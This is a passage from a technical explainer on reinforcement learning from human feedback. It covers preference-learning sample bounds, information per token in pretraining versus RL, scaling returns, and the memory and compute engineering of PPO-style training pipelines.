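In the second example, the better outcome always wins, so the comparisons show only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5, but an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worse than the middle outcome in the first case and better in the second. A reward model can therefore learn the size of a gap only if people's choices are somewhat inconsistent. RLHF depends on sizes as well as order because it maximises an average. For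 example, it may have to weigh a style of answer that usually succeeds against the harm when it fails.

### Large reward ranges

Real preferences are often close to this second example. If a question has one correct answer, nearly everyone prefers it to a wrong one, which means a large reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), the same quantity as the information in the table above, so α shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows. The factor 1/α² in the theorem is about 164,000 with gaps of up to 6, and nearly 500 million with gaps of up to 10. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conjecture that a finer analysis could ease it.

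Chen and colleagues attribute the exponential number of comparisons needed in online RLHF, where people judge new responses as training proceeds, to the choice of which responses to compare. Several methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. Once the policy is much better than the reference model, people nearly always prefer its responses, so the comparisons no longer show which of those responses are best.

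In an experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, policies trained this way for three rounds beat the starting model 89% of the time, but their rewards hardly improved between the second round and the third. When both responses came from the latest policy, the rewards kept rising. A trained preference model judged the responses in place of people.

The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose, SE-POPO, upgrades the opponent in stages. Within a stage, the policy learns to beat a fixed opponent, with a bonus that encourages it to try responses that might win. The resulting policy becomes the next opponent. Even against a weak opponent, one stage is enough to gain a fixed amount of reward, so the number of stages only has to grow in proportion to the reward range R. Once the opponent is good enough that the policy's responses are at most 1 point better, a shortfall in win rate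 translates into a shortfall in reward at most 20R times as large. The exponential factor disappears, and the number of comparisons is at most of order

d R⁷ / ε²

up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one, that preference probabilities are linear in d known features, and that the KL penalty is very small.

This result answers an open question, since earlier researchers had suspected that exponential growth was unavoidable. However, it doesn't guarantee a smaller labelling budget in ordinary cases. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is larger than exp(R) for every reward range R from 2 to 21, and a reward gap of 21 means that the worse response wins less than once in a billion comparisons. The measured gains were modest. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO's win rate was 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for a version of DPO that collects new comparisons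 each round.

### A faster rate with the KL penalty

The bounds so far grow as 1/ε² in the required accuracy ε. With a KL penalty in the objective, the growth can slow to 1/ε. To see why, suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and β = 1. Response A is really 0.1 points worse than B, but the reward model scores it 0.1 points better.

Without a penalty, the policy always chooses A and loses 0.1. With the penalty, the ideal policy gives A a probability of 0.475 and the trained policy gives it 0.525. The shortfall in the penalised objective is β times the KL divergence between the two policies, which is 0.005. If the true gap and the reward model's error were both half as large, the loss without a penalty would halve to 0.05, while the penalised shortfall would fall to a quarter of its size, 0.00125. Errors in the fitted reward shrink as 1/√n, so the penalised shortfall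 shrinks as 1/n.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) used this idea to prove a theorem about preferences in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Their algorithm first collects comparisons of the reference model's responses and fits a rough reward. It then trains an intermediate policy and collects a second batch of comparisons from that policy's responses. The second batch needs on the order of 1/(βε) comparisons, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this dependence. The faster rate applies only when ε is smaller than β. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it reduces the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 1,000, before constants and other factors.

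The theorem assumes that the reference model has good coverage, meaning that a reward function that is accurate on the model's typical responses must not be wildly wrong on its rare ones. The bound still contains a factor of exp(B), where B is the maximum reward, so the reward-range problem remains.

Two later results relax some of the conditions. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage assumption by using optimism, which adds a bonus to the estimated rewards of responses whose estimates are uncertain, so that the policy tries them. They proved this only for numerical rewards between 0 and 1, such as the outcome of a correctness check, and left the extension to preferences to future work.

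*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, October 2025) showed that preference learning can reach the 1/ε rate without optimism or pessimism, by fitting a reward and using the corresponding policy. The same procedure failed in the four-response example, but it works here because of the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty prevents the optimal policy from making any response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model, so data that cover the reference model's responses also cover the optimal policy's.

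That protection is strong at β = 1, where the ratio is at most 2.7, and weak at β = 0.1, where it can reach 22,000. For a fixed dataset, the bound contains a factor of exp(2/β), about 485 million at β = 0.1. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used β = 1 and six possible actions, greedy sampling did slightly worse than optimism. Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 also means that no comparison is very lopsided.

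The penalised objective is also an easier target. In the three-response example in the previous section, the policy that maximised it exactly had an expected reward of 1.02, compared with 2 for always giving the best response. Reaching that policy quickly is useful if the developer wants to stay near the reference model for other reasons.

If the goal is to maximise reward alone, β must shrink with ε. The optimal penalised policy falls short of the best response by at most β log(1/p), where p is that response's probability under the reference model. This bound equals ε when β = ε/log(1/p). Substituting that value into 1/(βε) gives log(1/p)/ε², so the faster 1/ε rate for fixed β no longer holds.

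### Why pretraining makes the problem manageable

Pretraining is maximum likelihood estimation too, but developers don't rely on theorems like these to decide how much text they need. They train a series of smaller models, measure the loss on unseen text, and fit a curve such as

loss = E + c₁/Pᵃ + c₂/Tᵇ

where P is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. In DeepMind's 2022 fit for its Chinchilla models, a was about 0.34 and b about 0.28, so ten times as much text roughly halves the last term. That is slow progress per example. In a textbook problem with a fixed number of parameters and a correct model, ten times the data cuts the excess loss to a tenth. Pretraining can afford the slower rate because more text requires no more human judgements. The power law is an observed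 regularity with no proof behind it, but developers can test its predictions on each larger model.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that the relevant quantity for later training is coverage, the probability that the pretrained model gives to high-quality responses. Low loss on text does not guarantee good coverage, because two models can have the same loss and different coverage. Suppose that every prompt has one good response. The first model gives it a probability of 0.01 on all prompts, while the second gives it 0.1 on half of them and 0.001 on the rest. The average negative log-probability is 4.6 for both. With 1,000 attempts per prompt, the first model almost always produces the good response, while the second does so on only 82% of prompts. With ten attempts, the first model produces it on 10% of prompts and the second on 33%.

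*The Coverage Principle* proves that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, even though the training loss has no term for it. Coverage on new text also improves faster than the loss does, because it depends less on the length of the text.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out which resource requirements depend on coverage. Their coverage coefficient, C, is the largest ratio of any response's probability under the optimal penalised policy to its probability under the base model. Roughly, it is the number of responses the base model must generate before a very good one appears by chance. Their main results assume that only the policy's last layer is trainable and that rewards are numerical, though their algorithm extends to comparisons.

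Coverage turns out not to be essential for saving on feedback. A method that just samples from its current policy may need a number of judgements that grows with C. But an algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative responses can manage with order d²/ε² judgements, however poor the base model is. The catch is in the computation. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm has to generate at least on the order of

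min(C, exp(R/β))

responses, where R is again the reward range. They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses little feedback and whose running time grows only polynomially with C.

If the best responses to each prompt together have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the base model, C is at most 1,000, which is small enough to be practical. A model that chose its tokens at random would give any particular 100-token response a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. With R = 10 and β = 0.1, the worst-case minimum would then be about 10⁴³ responses, which is too many to generate even if judging them cost nothing.

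## Information gained per unit of computing

Pretraining corrects a model at every token, while in reinforcement learning a model may generate thousands of tokens before it receives a single score. The information from both kinds of feedback can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An event to which the model gave probability p provides −log₂ p bits when it happens, so less likely events provide more information. The pretraining loss is the same quantity with natural logarithms, and dividing it by ln 2, or about 0.69, converts it to bits.

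### Bits per token

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from a token at the start of pretraining. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11 bits. When it can also use the preceding text, most tokens become fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain for most of training.

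Ord checks this estimate against GPT-4, which has roughly 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At around 30 bits per parameter, the model has 3 bits of storage for each token. The 30-bit figure is generous, since *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites research in which neural networks could store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could store only 0.2 bits per token, much less information than the text contains.

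In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, an entire rollout provides at most 1 bit. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. Even a rollout of 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that a rollout could run to a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token. These maximums are 30,000 and 3 million times smaller than 3 bits per token.

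Ord presents these numbers as upper limits on how much a model can learn. A model may not use all the information it receives. However, a reward that gives partial credit can provide more than 1 bit. Some bits are also less useful than others, and those that encode the exact wording of a hasty internet comment have almost no value.

### The effect of the pass rate

A pass/fail reward provides a full bit of information only when the policy succeeds half the time. If p is the chance of success, the average information in the reward is its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Supervised training shows the model the right answer, which provides −log₂ p bits. The table compares the two amounts for a question whose only right answer is one token long.

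| Chance that the model answers correctly | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass/fail verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

In the top row, where the model guesses among 100,000 tokens, the right answer provides about 90,000 times as much information as a verdict. This disadvantage is in addition to the one from long rollouts. A policy that starts there has to increase its pass rate tenfold four times to reach 0.1. Until then, each verdict provides less than half a bit.

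The bottom row makes reinforcement learning look better than it is, because the 0.15 bits cover only the case where the right answer is the one the model considered 90% likely. If the model's probabilities are accurate, it will be wrong one time in ten, and seeing the right answer then provides at least 3.3 bits. The average over both cases is at least 0.47 bits, so seeing the right answer is never less informative on average than a verdict on a guess.

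Reinforcement learning therefore needs something else to raise the pass rate first. Pretraining provides most of this increase, and *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that developers buy so many demonstrations from human experts for the same reason. Developers can also choose prompts of suitable difficulty. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) improved final performance by leaving out prompts on which all rollouts had the same reward, and by permanently dropping prompts once the policy solved them at least 90% of the time.

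If the goal is reliability, dropping easy prompts is a drawback because the model still occasionally fails on them. At a pass rate of 99%, a verdict provides 0.08 bits on average, so it takes more than 12 rollouts to gain one bit about the remaining failures.

### Two channels in human feedback

In RLHF, information passes from people to the reward model through comparisons, and from the reward model to the policy through scores. These two channels have very different limits.

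A comparison provides at most 1 bit, and less if labellers make mistakes. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Suppose one response in each pair is better, and each labeller independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two labellers then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which equals 0.73 when e is about 0.16. These errors create 0.64 bits of uncertainty, which leaves 0.36 bits per label. The result depends somewhat on how the errors are distributed across pairs. If labellers were always right on 46% of pairs and guessed on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time, but the average label would provide 0.46 bits.

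Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so the 36 comparisons from ranking them contain at most 18.5 bits in total. Even if all of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts had come with nine responses and a perfect ranking, the labels would have contained about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, a model gets that much from 200,000 tokens of text, about the length of a long novel.

The second channel has no such fixed total, because the reward model can score as many rollouts as the developer can generate. Each score is also a number rather than a pass or fail. Thinking Machines derives a limit on how much information about the reward function a policy-gradient update can get from one rollout. The log-probability gradient in the update depends only on the policy and the text it produced, so all the information about the reward function comes from the advantage. If the advantage has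 B distinguishable values, the limit is log₂ B bits, regardless of model size. A score with 16 distinguishable levels therefore provides at most 4 bits.

At 4 bits each, a million rollouts could provide 4 million bits, over six times the maximum for InstructGPT's labels. But by the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information about its source, so the policy can't learn more about the labellers' preferences than the labels revealed. The rest of what it learns comes from the reward model, including its errors. Some of this is valuable, because the reward model's knowledge of language from pretraining lets it apply a few labels to many new responses.

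Extra rollouts can bring the policy closer to the best policy for a given reward model, but giving the reward model more information about people requires more labels. Verifiable rewards don't require human feedback during training, and every new problem with a checkable answer adds information.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning often improves language models greatly within a few hundred steps, even though, judging by these counts, it should barely work. The likely reason is that a larger share of the information it provides is relevant to the task. A reward depends only on success, whereas reducing pretraining loss requires a model to predict names, phrasing and even spelling mistakes, most of which have nothing to do with solving a particular problem.

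*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about demonstrations. Nothing in a demonstration marks which of its features made the answer good, so supervised training has to treat every token as equally important. In reinforcement learning, helpful features correlate with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many rollouts.

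Supervised training on a model's own successful rollouts tends to do worse than policy gradients. This doesn't show that sparse information beats dense information, though some practitioners take it as further support for that view. The policy wrote those rollouts, so the only new information in them is that they succeeded. A naive bit count would predict that supervised training should do far better, because it counts the target at every token as new information. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, REINFORCE *is* supervised training on successes. If policy gradients do better, the reason must be something else, perhaps the negative advantages they give to failures or their use of fresher rollouts.

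Better evidence comes from experiments that restrict how much of the model can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. This addition is the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems even at rank 1, which for Llama 3.1 8B means training 3 million parameters instead of 8 billion. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so pass/fail rewards provided at most about 320,000 bits, which 3 million parameters can easily store. In supervised training, LoRA fell behind full training as the low-rank additions ran out of capacity.

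Morris and colleagues went much further and trained only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. With reinforcement learning, this raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised training of 13 parameters reached 83%. With about 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

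The training used 7,500 problems, four rollouts per problem and three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 rollouts. At 1 bit per rollout, the rewards could have provided up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times what 26 bytes can store. The limit of 1 bit per rollout therefore did not constrain learning in this experiment.

The gain may overstate how much the model learned about mathematics. Under a different set-up in the same paper, the model already scored 88% on GSM8K before this training, so part of the improvement could come from adapting to the prompt or answer format. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, and the supervised runs used solutions that the model had not written. The results on harder tests are more convincing, as training 13 parameters raised the average across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from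 full training.

Sparse updates are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning gains less information. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning had changed only about 5% to 30% of the parameters by more than a tiny threshold, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94%. Their other experiments suggest that this difference depends on how closely the training data resembles the model's own outputs, rather than on the number of bits learned. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers changed only 9% of the parameters, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own changed about 93%.

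Sparsity, then, seems to depend mostly on whether the training text resembles what the policy already writes. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a teacher model gives feedback on every token of the policy's own responses. The updates were again sparse, despite the much richer signal.

The small-parameter experiments are easiest to explain if reinforcement learning mainly selects among things the model can already do. If the base model uses the right strategy in one of every 1,000 attempts, picking out that strategy takes only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). Constructing a strategy the model never uses could take far more bits.

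In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such selection in Qwen3-14B-Base. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the average number of different strategies in a set of responses to the same question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to that question. The base model may still have been able to use some of these strategies, because a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

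Ord suspects that reinforcement learning improves a narrower range of skills because it supplies so little information. Pretraining on varied text improves thousands of skills that nobody chose to train, while reinforcement learning improves mainly the skills that its tasks require. The results of Cheng and colleagues partly support this. Reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems improved mathematics in both a Qwen and a Gemma model, but on many other tasks one model's scores rose while the other's fell. Supervised training on mathematics solutions generally harmed other skills more, even though it supplied more information. Breadth seems to depend on the variety of the data as well as the amount of information. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, includes the question of when pass/fail rewards are statistically sufficient and when richer supervision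 is necessary.

### Returns to more computing

The amount learned per unit of computing can also change as training scales up. Most public measurements of this come from games and tasks with verifiable rewards. With a reward model trained on human preferences, the labels would also limit how much the model can learn from additional rollouts.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), used charts for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 to estimate how accuracy improves with computing. Spending 100 times as much computing on each answer raised o1's accuracy on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%. Spending 100 times as much on reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In both charts, accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing, but the slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep. At that rate, going from 20% to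 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the combined curve for o1 and o3, where accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in computing.

Ord also estimates that it would take a million times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more pretraining, which is about the increase between successive GPT models up to GPT-4. This figure is shakier because it combines the chart readings with other researchers' rough estimates of how inference trades off against training.

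The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because it started at perhaps 1% of the compute used for pretraining. Once the two use equal compute, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

The low information per token doesn't by itself explain these poor returns. Suppose that one method's performance is a + b log C, where C is the amount of computing, and that another method always needs k times as much computing for the same result. The second method's performance is

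a + b log(C/k) = (a − b log k) + b log C

The curve shifts, but its slope is still b. Even if k is 10,000, each tenfold increase in computing brings the same improvement as before. The slope is lower only if learning becomes less efficient as training goes on.

Longer rollouts could have this effect. If their length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, total computing grows with the square of that number, and 100 times as much computing produces only 10 times as many rollouts. If performance depends on the logarithm of the number of rollouts, each tenfold increase in computing then improves it half as much as it would with rollouts of constant length. Thinking Machines did see rollouts lengthen during training, though not necessarily at this rate. Returns can also fall when the policy already solves most of its problems or overfits to them, and developers can counter both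 with new and harder problems.

Epoch AI's newsletter *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's evidence is limited, because the charts have few data points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing axis. Ord found a later version with relative numbers, which confirmed the hundredfold range, but the absolute amounts remain unknown.

Epoch AI's more serious objection is that the slope depends on the training algorithm. OpenAI had little reason to optimise reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost, so later methods may well have better returns. The newsletter also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This makes long answers less of a burden over time, but it is weak evidence about the returns to reinforcement learning.

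Khatri and colleagues provide better data on how algorithms affect those returns. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each an hour of work by one AI chip, and modelled the pass rate as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, M is the computing needed for half the total gain, and B is the steepness. With B = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as much computing as reaching half of it. With B = 2, it takes three times as much. A constant inefficiency would multiply M by a fixed factor and leave A and B unchanged.

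Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an eight-billion-parameter model, and the extrapolation closely matched the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. However, the validation problems came from the same dataset as the training problems, so this did not test wider ability.

Different training recipes had different ceilings. In one comparison, higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing rollouts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. The shorter rollouts would score better on a bit count because they provide more verdicts per token, but longer reasoning presumably lets the policy solve problems that it otherwise could not. A larger model surpassed the eight-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth as much computing for reinforcement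 learning.

Because the curve is S-shaped, its slope on a logarithmic scale changes during training, and a straight line that fits well over a limited range can overestimate later progress. Cheng and colleagues tested this by fitting an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of training, then continuing to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so early results may not show whether a ceiling is near. After that, a run trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a run trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

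The choice of performance measure also affects the curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two computer games. Average game scores from smaller runs did not reliably predict those of larger runs. They then compared every pair of agents on the same game levels, counted how often each one scored higher, and used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into Elo ratings like those in chess. The best achievable rating rose linearly with the logarithm of computing, and this trend gave useful predictions for runs up to 100 times larger. Each tenfold increase in computing added about 224 points in one game and 241 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that advantage wins almost 80% of comparisons.

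How much a model gains from reinforcement learning also depends on its pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to vary both stages, which would be too expensive to do with large language models. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces made of possible moves, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. They also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and this improvement rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

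For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computing for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total computing increased, when the goal was to solve a puzzle on the first attempt. Reinforcement learning did little or nothing to improve the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and additional pretraining was often a better use of the same computing for that goal.

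## The machinery each method needs

In a pretraining step, the program reads a batch of text, runs the model forward to get predictions and backward to get the gradient, and updates the parameters. For large models this takes thousands of GPUs, but every step repeats the same work, so engineers can tune one program and leave it running.

A PPO step begins with prompts and no responses to train on. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, a paper on RLHF software, divide it into three stages:

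1. **Generation.** The policy writes a response to every prompt in the batch.
2. **Preparation.** The reward model scores each response, the reference model computes token probabilities for the KL penalty, and the critic predicts the final reward at each token. Each of these takes one forward pass.
3. **Training.** The program calculates the advantages and updates the policy and the critic.

Only the training stage resembles pretraining, and it updates two networks instead of one.

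### Memory and arithmetic

Training a parameter takes far more memory than using it. A common arrangement needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that the Adam optimiser maintains. A frozen model needs only the first 2 bytes. With 70 billion parameters, a model being trained therefore takes 1.12 terabytes and a frozen one takes 0.14.

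| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Policy | None | 1.12 TB |
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, critic | Reward model, reference model | 2.52 TB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 1.40 TB |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 1.12 TB |

PPO needs at least 32 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each just to hold these numbers, compared with 14 for pretraining. Both need more memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports moving the reference and reward models to ordinary computer memory even with 6.9-billion-parameter models on eight H100 GPUs.

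Generation also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't recompute them for each new one. In a model with the design of Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token. Sheng and colleagues trained on batches of 1,024 prompts, with 1,024 tokens in each prompt and each response. Caching a whole batch at once would take about 690 gigabytes, nearly five times as much as the model's parameters. Systems can generate the batch in smaller groups, but this takes longer.

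The difference in arithmetic is larger than the difference in memory. For a model with N parameters, a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A backward pass takes about twice as many, so pretraining costs 6N per token. PPO with four equal-sized models and one training pass over each batch costs about 20N:

| Part of the PPO step | Operations per token |
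|---|---|
| Generating the response | 2N |
| Scoring it with the reward model | 2N |
| Computing reference probabilities | 2N |
| Computing the critic's predictions | 2N |
| Updating the policy | 6N |
| Updating the critic | 6N |

With four training passes over each batch, the total rises to 56N. These counts leave out the prompts and the extra computation for attention in long texts.

### Why generation takes most of the time

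Generation accounts for only a tenth of the 20N operations, but it usually takes the largest share of the time because the whole network has to run once for each new token. Training can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel.

On every run, the GPUs must read all the parameters from memory, which is 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Eight A100 GPUs can read this in about 9 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so the processors are idle more than 99% of the time when generating a single response.

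Generating many responses at once is more efficient because they share each reading of the parameters. On an A100, reading the parameters and doing the arithmetic take equally long at roughly 150 simultaneous responses, ignoring the KV cache. But the cache limits how many responses fit in memory, and the batch shrinks as responses finish.

In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that responses in a dataset of one million chatbot conversations had a median length of 378 tokens and a 95th percentile of 1,373. If a batch with these lengths includes one response that reaches 2,048 tokens, the limit in their experiments, at least half of the responses finish in the first 20% of the generation steps. In one of their measurements, a copy of the model writing 24 responses produced 1,453 tokens per second, while a copy with one response left produced 103.

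In the same study, generation took more than 68.4% of total RLHF time. The experiments used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on a server with eight L40S GPUs.

Sheng and colleagues found that generation took up to 81.2% of the time in NeMo-Aligner, an Nvidia system, on a cluster of up to 128 A100 GPUs. That version had no KV cache, so the figure is a poor guide to RLHF in general. In an example from their own system, generation and policy training together took 58.9% of the time, so generation alone took less. However, they forced all responses to be the same length, which removes the wait for the longest one. Generation probably takes a larger share of the time for reasoning models, whose rollouts can run to tens of thousands of tokens and vary greatly in length.

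### Ways to keep the GPUs busy

Training and generation each run fastest with a different division of the model among GPUs. On eight GPUs, training might split a seven-billion-parameter model into eight parts, while generation runs faster with four copies of the model, each split in two. Sheng and colleagues found that using two parts instead of eight cut generation time for a model of this size by 60%. Because the divisions differ, the program has to rearrange the parameters between the stages. If the stages run on separate machines, it has to send 140 gigabytes over the network at every step for a 70-billion-parameter policy, which can take up to 36.4% of the step's time.

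HybridFlow runs training and generation on the same GPUs. It groups the GPUs so that the share of the model each one needs for generation includes the part it already holds for training, and each GPU only has to fetch the rest. This shortened the transition between the two stages by up to 89%, or 78 seconds, for 70-billion-parameter models. HybridFlow requires more specialised software, about 12,000 lines of Python on top of existing libraries for training and generation.

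Developers also have to decide which models share GPUs. PPO's four models can be grouped in 15 ways. Models on the same GPUs run one at a time, while models on separate GPUs can run in parallel but often wait for each other. Sheng and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the GPUs for the policy and the critic sat idle a third of the time. With 13-billion-parameter models, running all four on the same GPUs was fastest on clusters of 16 to 64 GPUs, but giving each model its own GPUs was fastest on 128. When all 128 GPUs ran the same model, a fixed batch no longer gave every GPU enough work.

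Sharing GPUs can also mean moving models in and out of GPU memory. *WeChat-YATT* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Tencent's training software, reports that this takes between 20 seconds and nearly a minute for a 32-billion-parameter model. That is short compared with the tens of minutes spent on generation and training. The delays add up when the recipe discards prompts on which every response earned the same reward and generates replacements, because each extra round can require another swap between the policy and the reward model.

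Even a well-chosen placement can become unsuitable during a run. *G-Core* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the Tencent system, reports that responses grow longer as models learn to reason, by amounts hard to predict. The software therefore monitors how busy the GPUs are and moves GPUs between the policy and the reward model during training.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the policy checks them all in one forward pass and keeps those that pass. This preserves the policy's probabilities, so it doesn't change what the policy would learn. It helps most when few responses in the batch are still unfinished, because checking extra tokens then uses processors that would otherwise be idle. With a full batch, the checks take processor time away from generating other responses.

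Wang and colleagues got only 1.18 times the normal generation speed from ordinary speculative decoding. Adjusting the number of draft tokens to the workload raised this to 1.95, and moving unfinished responses to less busy GPUs raised it to 2.32. Over all of RLHF, their system was on average 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as the software they built it on. It needs a draft model that resembles the policy, about 15 minutes of measurements before training, and scheduling that takes less than 4% of the running time.

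Another option is asynchronous training, in which some GPUs keep generating responses while others update the policy. Training doesn't have to wait for the longest response, but the responses come from slightly outdated policies. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that parts of the same response may even come from several successive versions of the policy.

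PPO's probability ratios correct for outdated responses one token at a time. The reward applies to the whole response, though, and the exact weight for a response is the product of its token ratios. Zheng and colleagues show that correcting token by token amounts to replacing this product with 1 plus the sum of the individual deviations. For a 1,000-token response in which every ratio deviates in the same direction, the approximation behaves as follows:

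| Ratio for each token | Exact weight for the response | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.100 |
| 1.001 | 2.72 | 2 |
| 1.01 | 21,000 | 11 |

Only small amounts of staleness are therefore tolerable. In practice the deviations partly cancel, so the last row is an extreme case. Wu, He and colleagues kept training itself synchronous. They warn that overlapping it with generation can slow the policy's convergence, and report that many of their engineers find the trade-off an extra mental burden.

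### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Even without deliberate overlap, the data can be off-policy, meaning they come from a different policy than the one being trained. Most systems generate responses with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently.

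Most models use BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Rounding to this format can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice and rounds after each addition, it gets 1 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1, it gets about 1.0078. A large model performs billions of such operations per token, and the differences can build up.

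Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem with experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The generation program gave some tokens a probability of 1, while the training program gave the same tokens a probability of 0. The average difference is usually tiny, so it is easy to dismiss as harmless noise.

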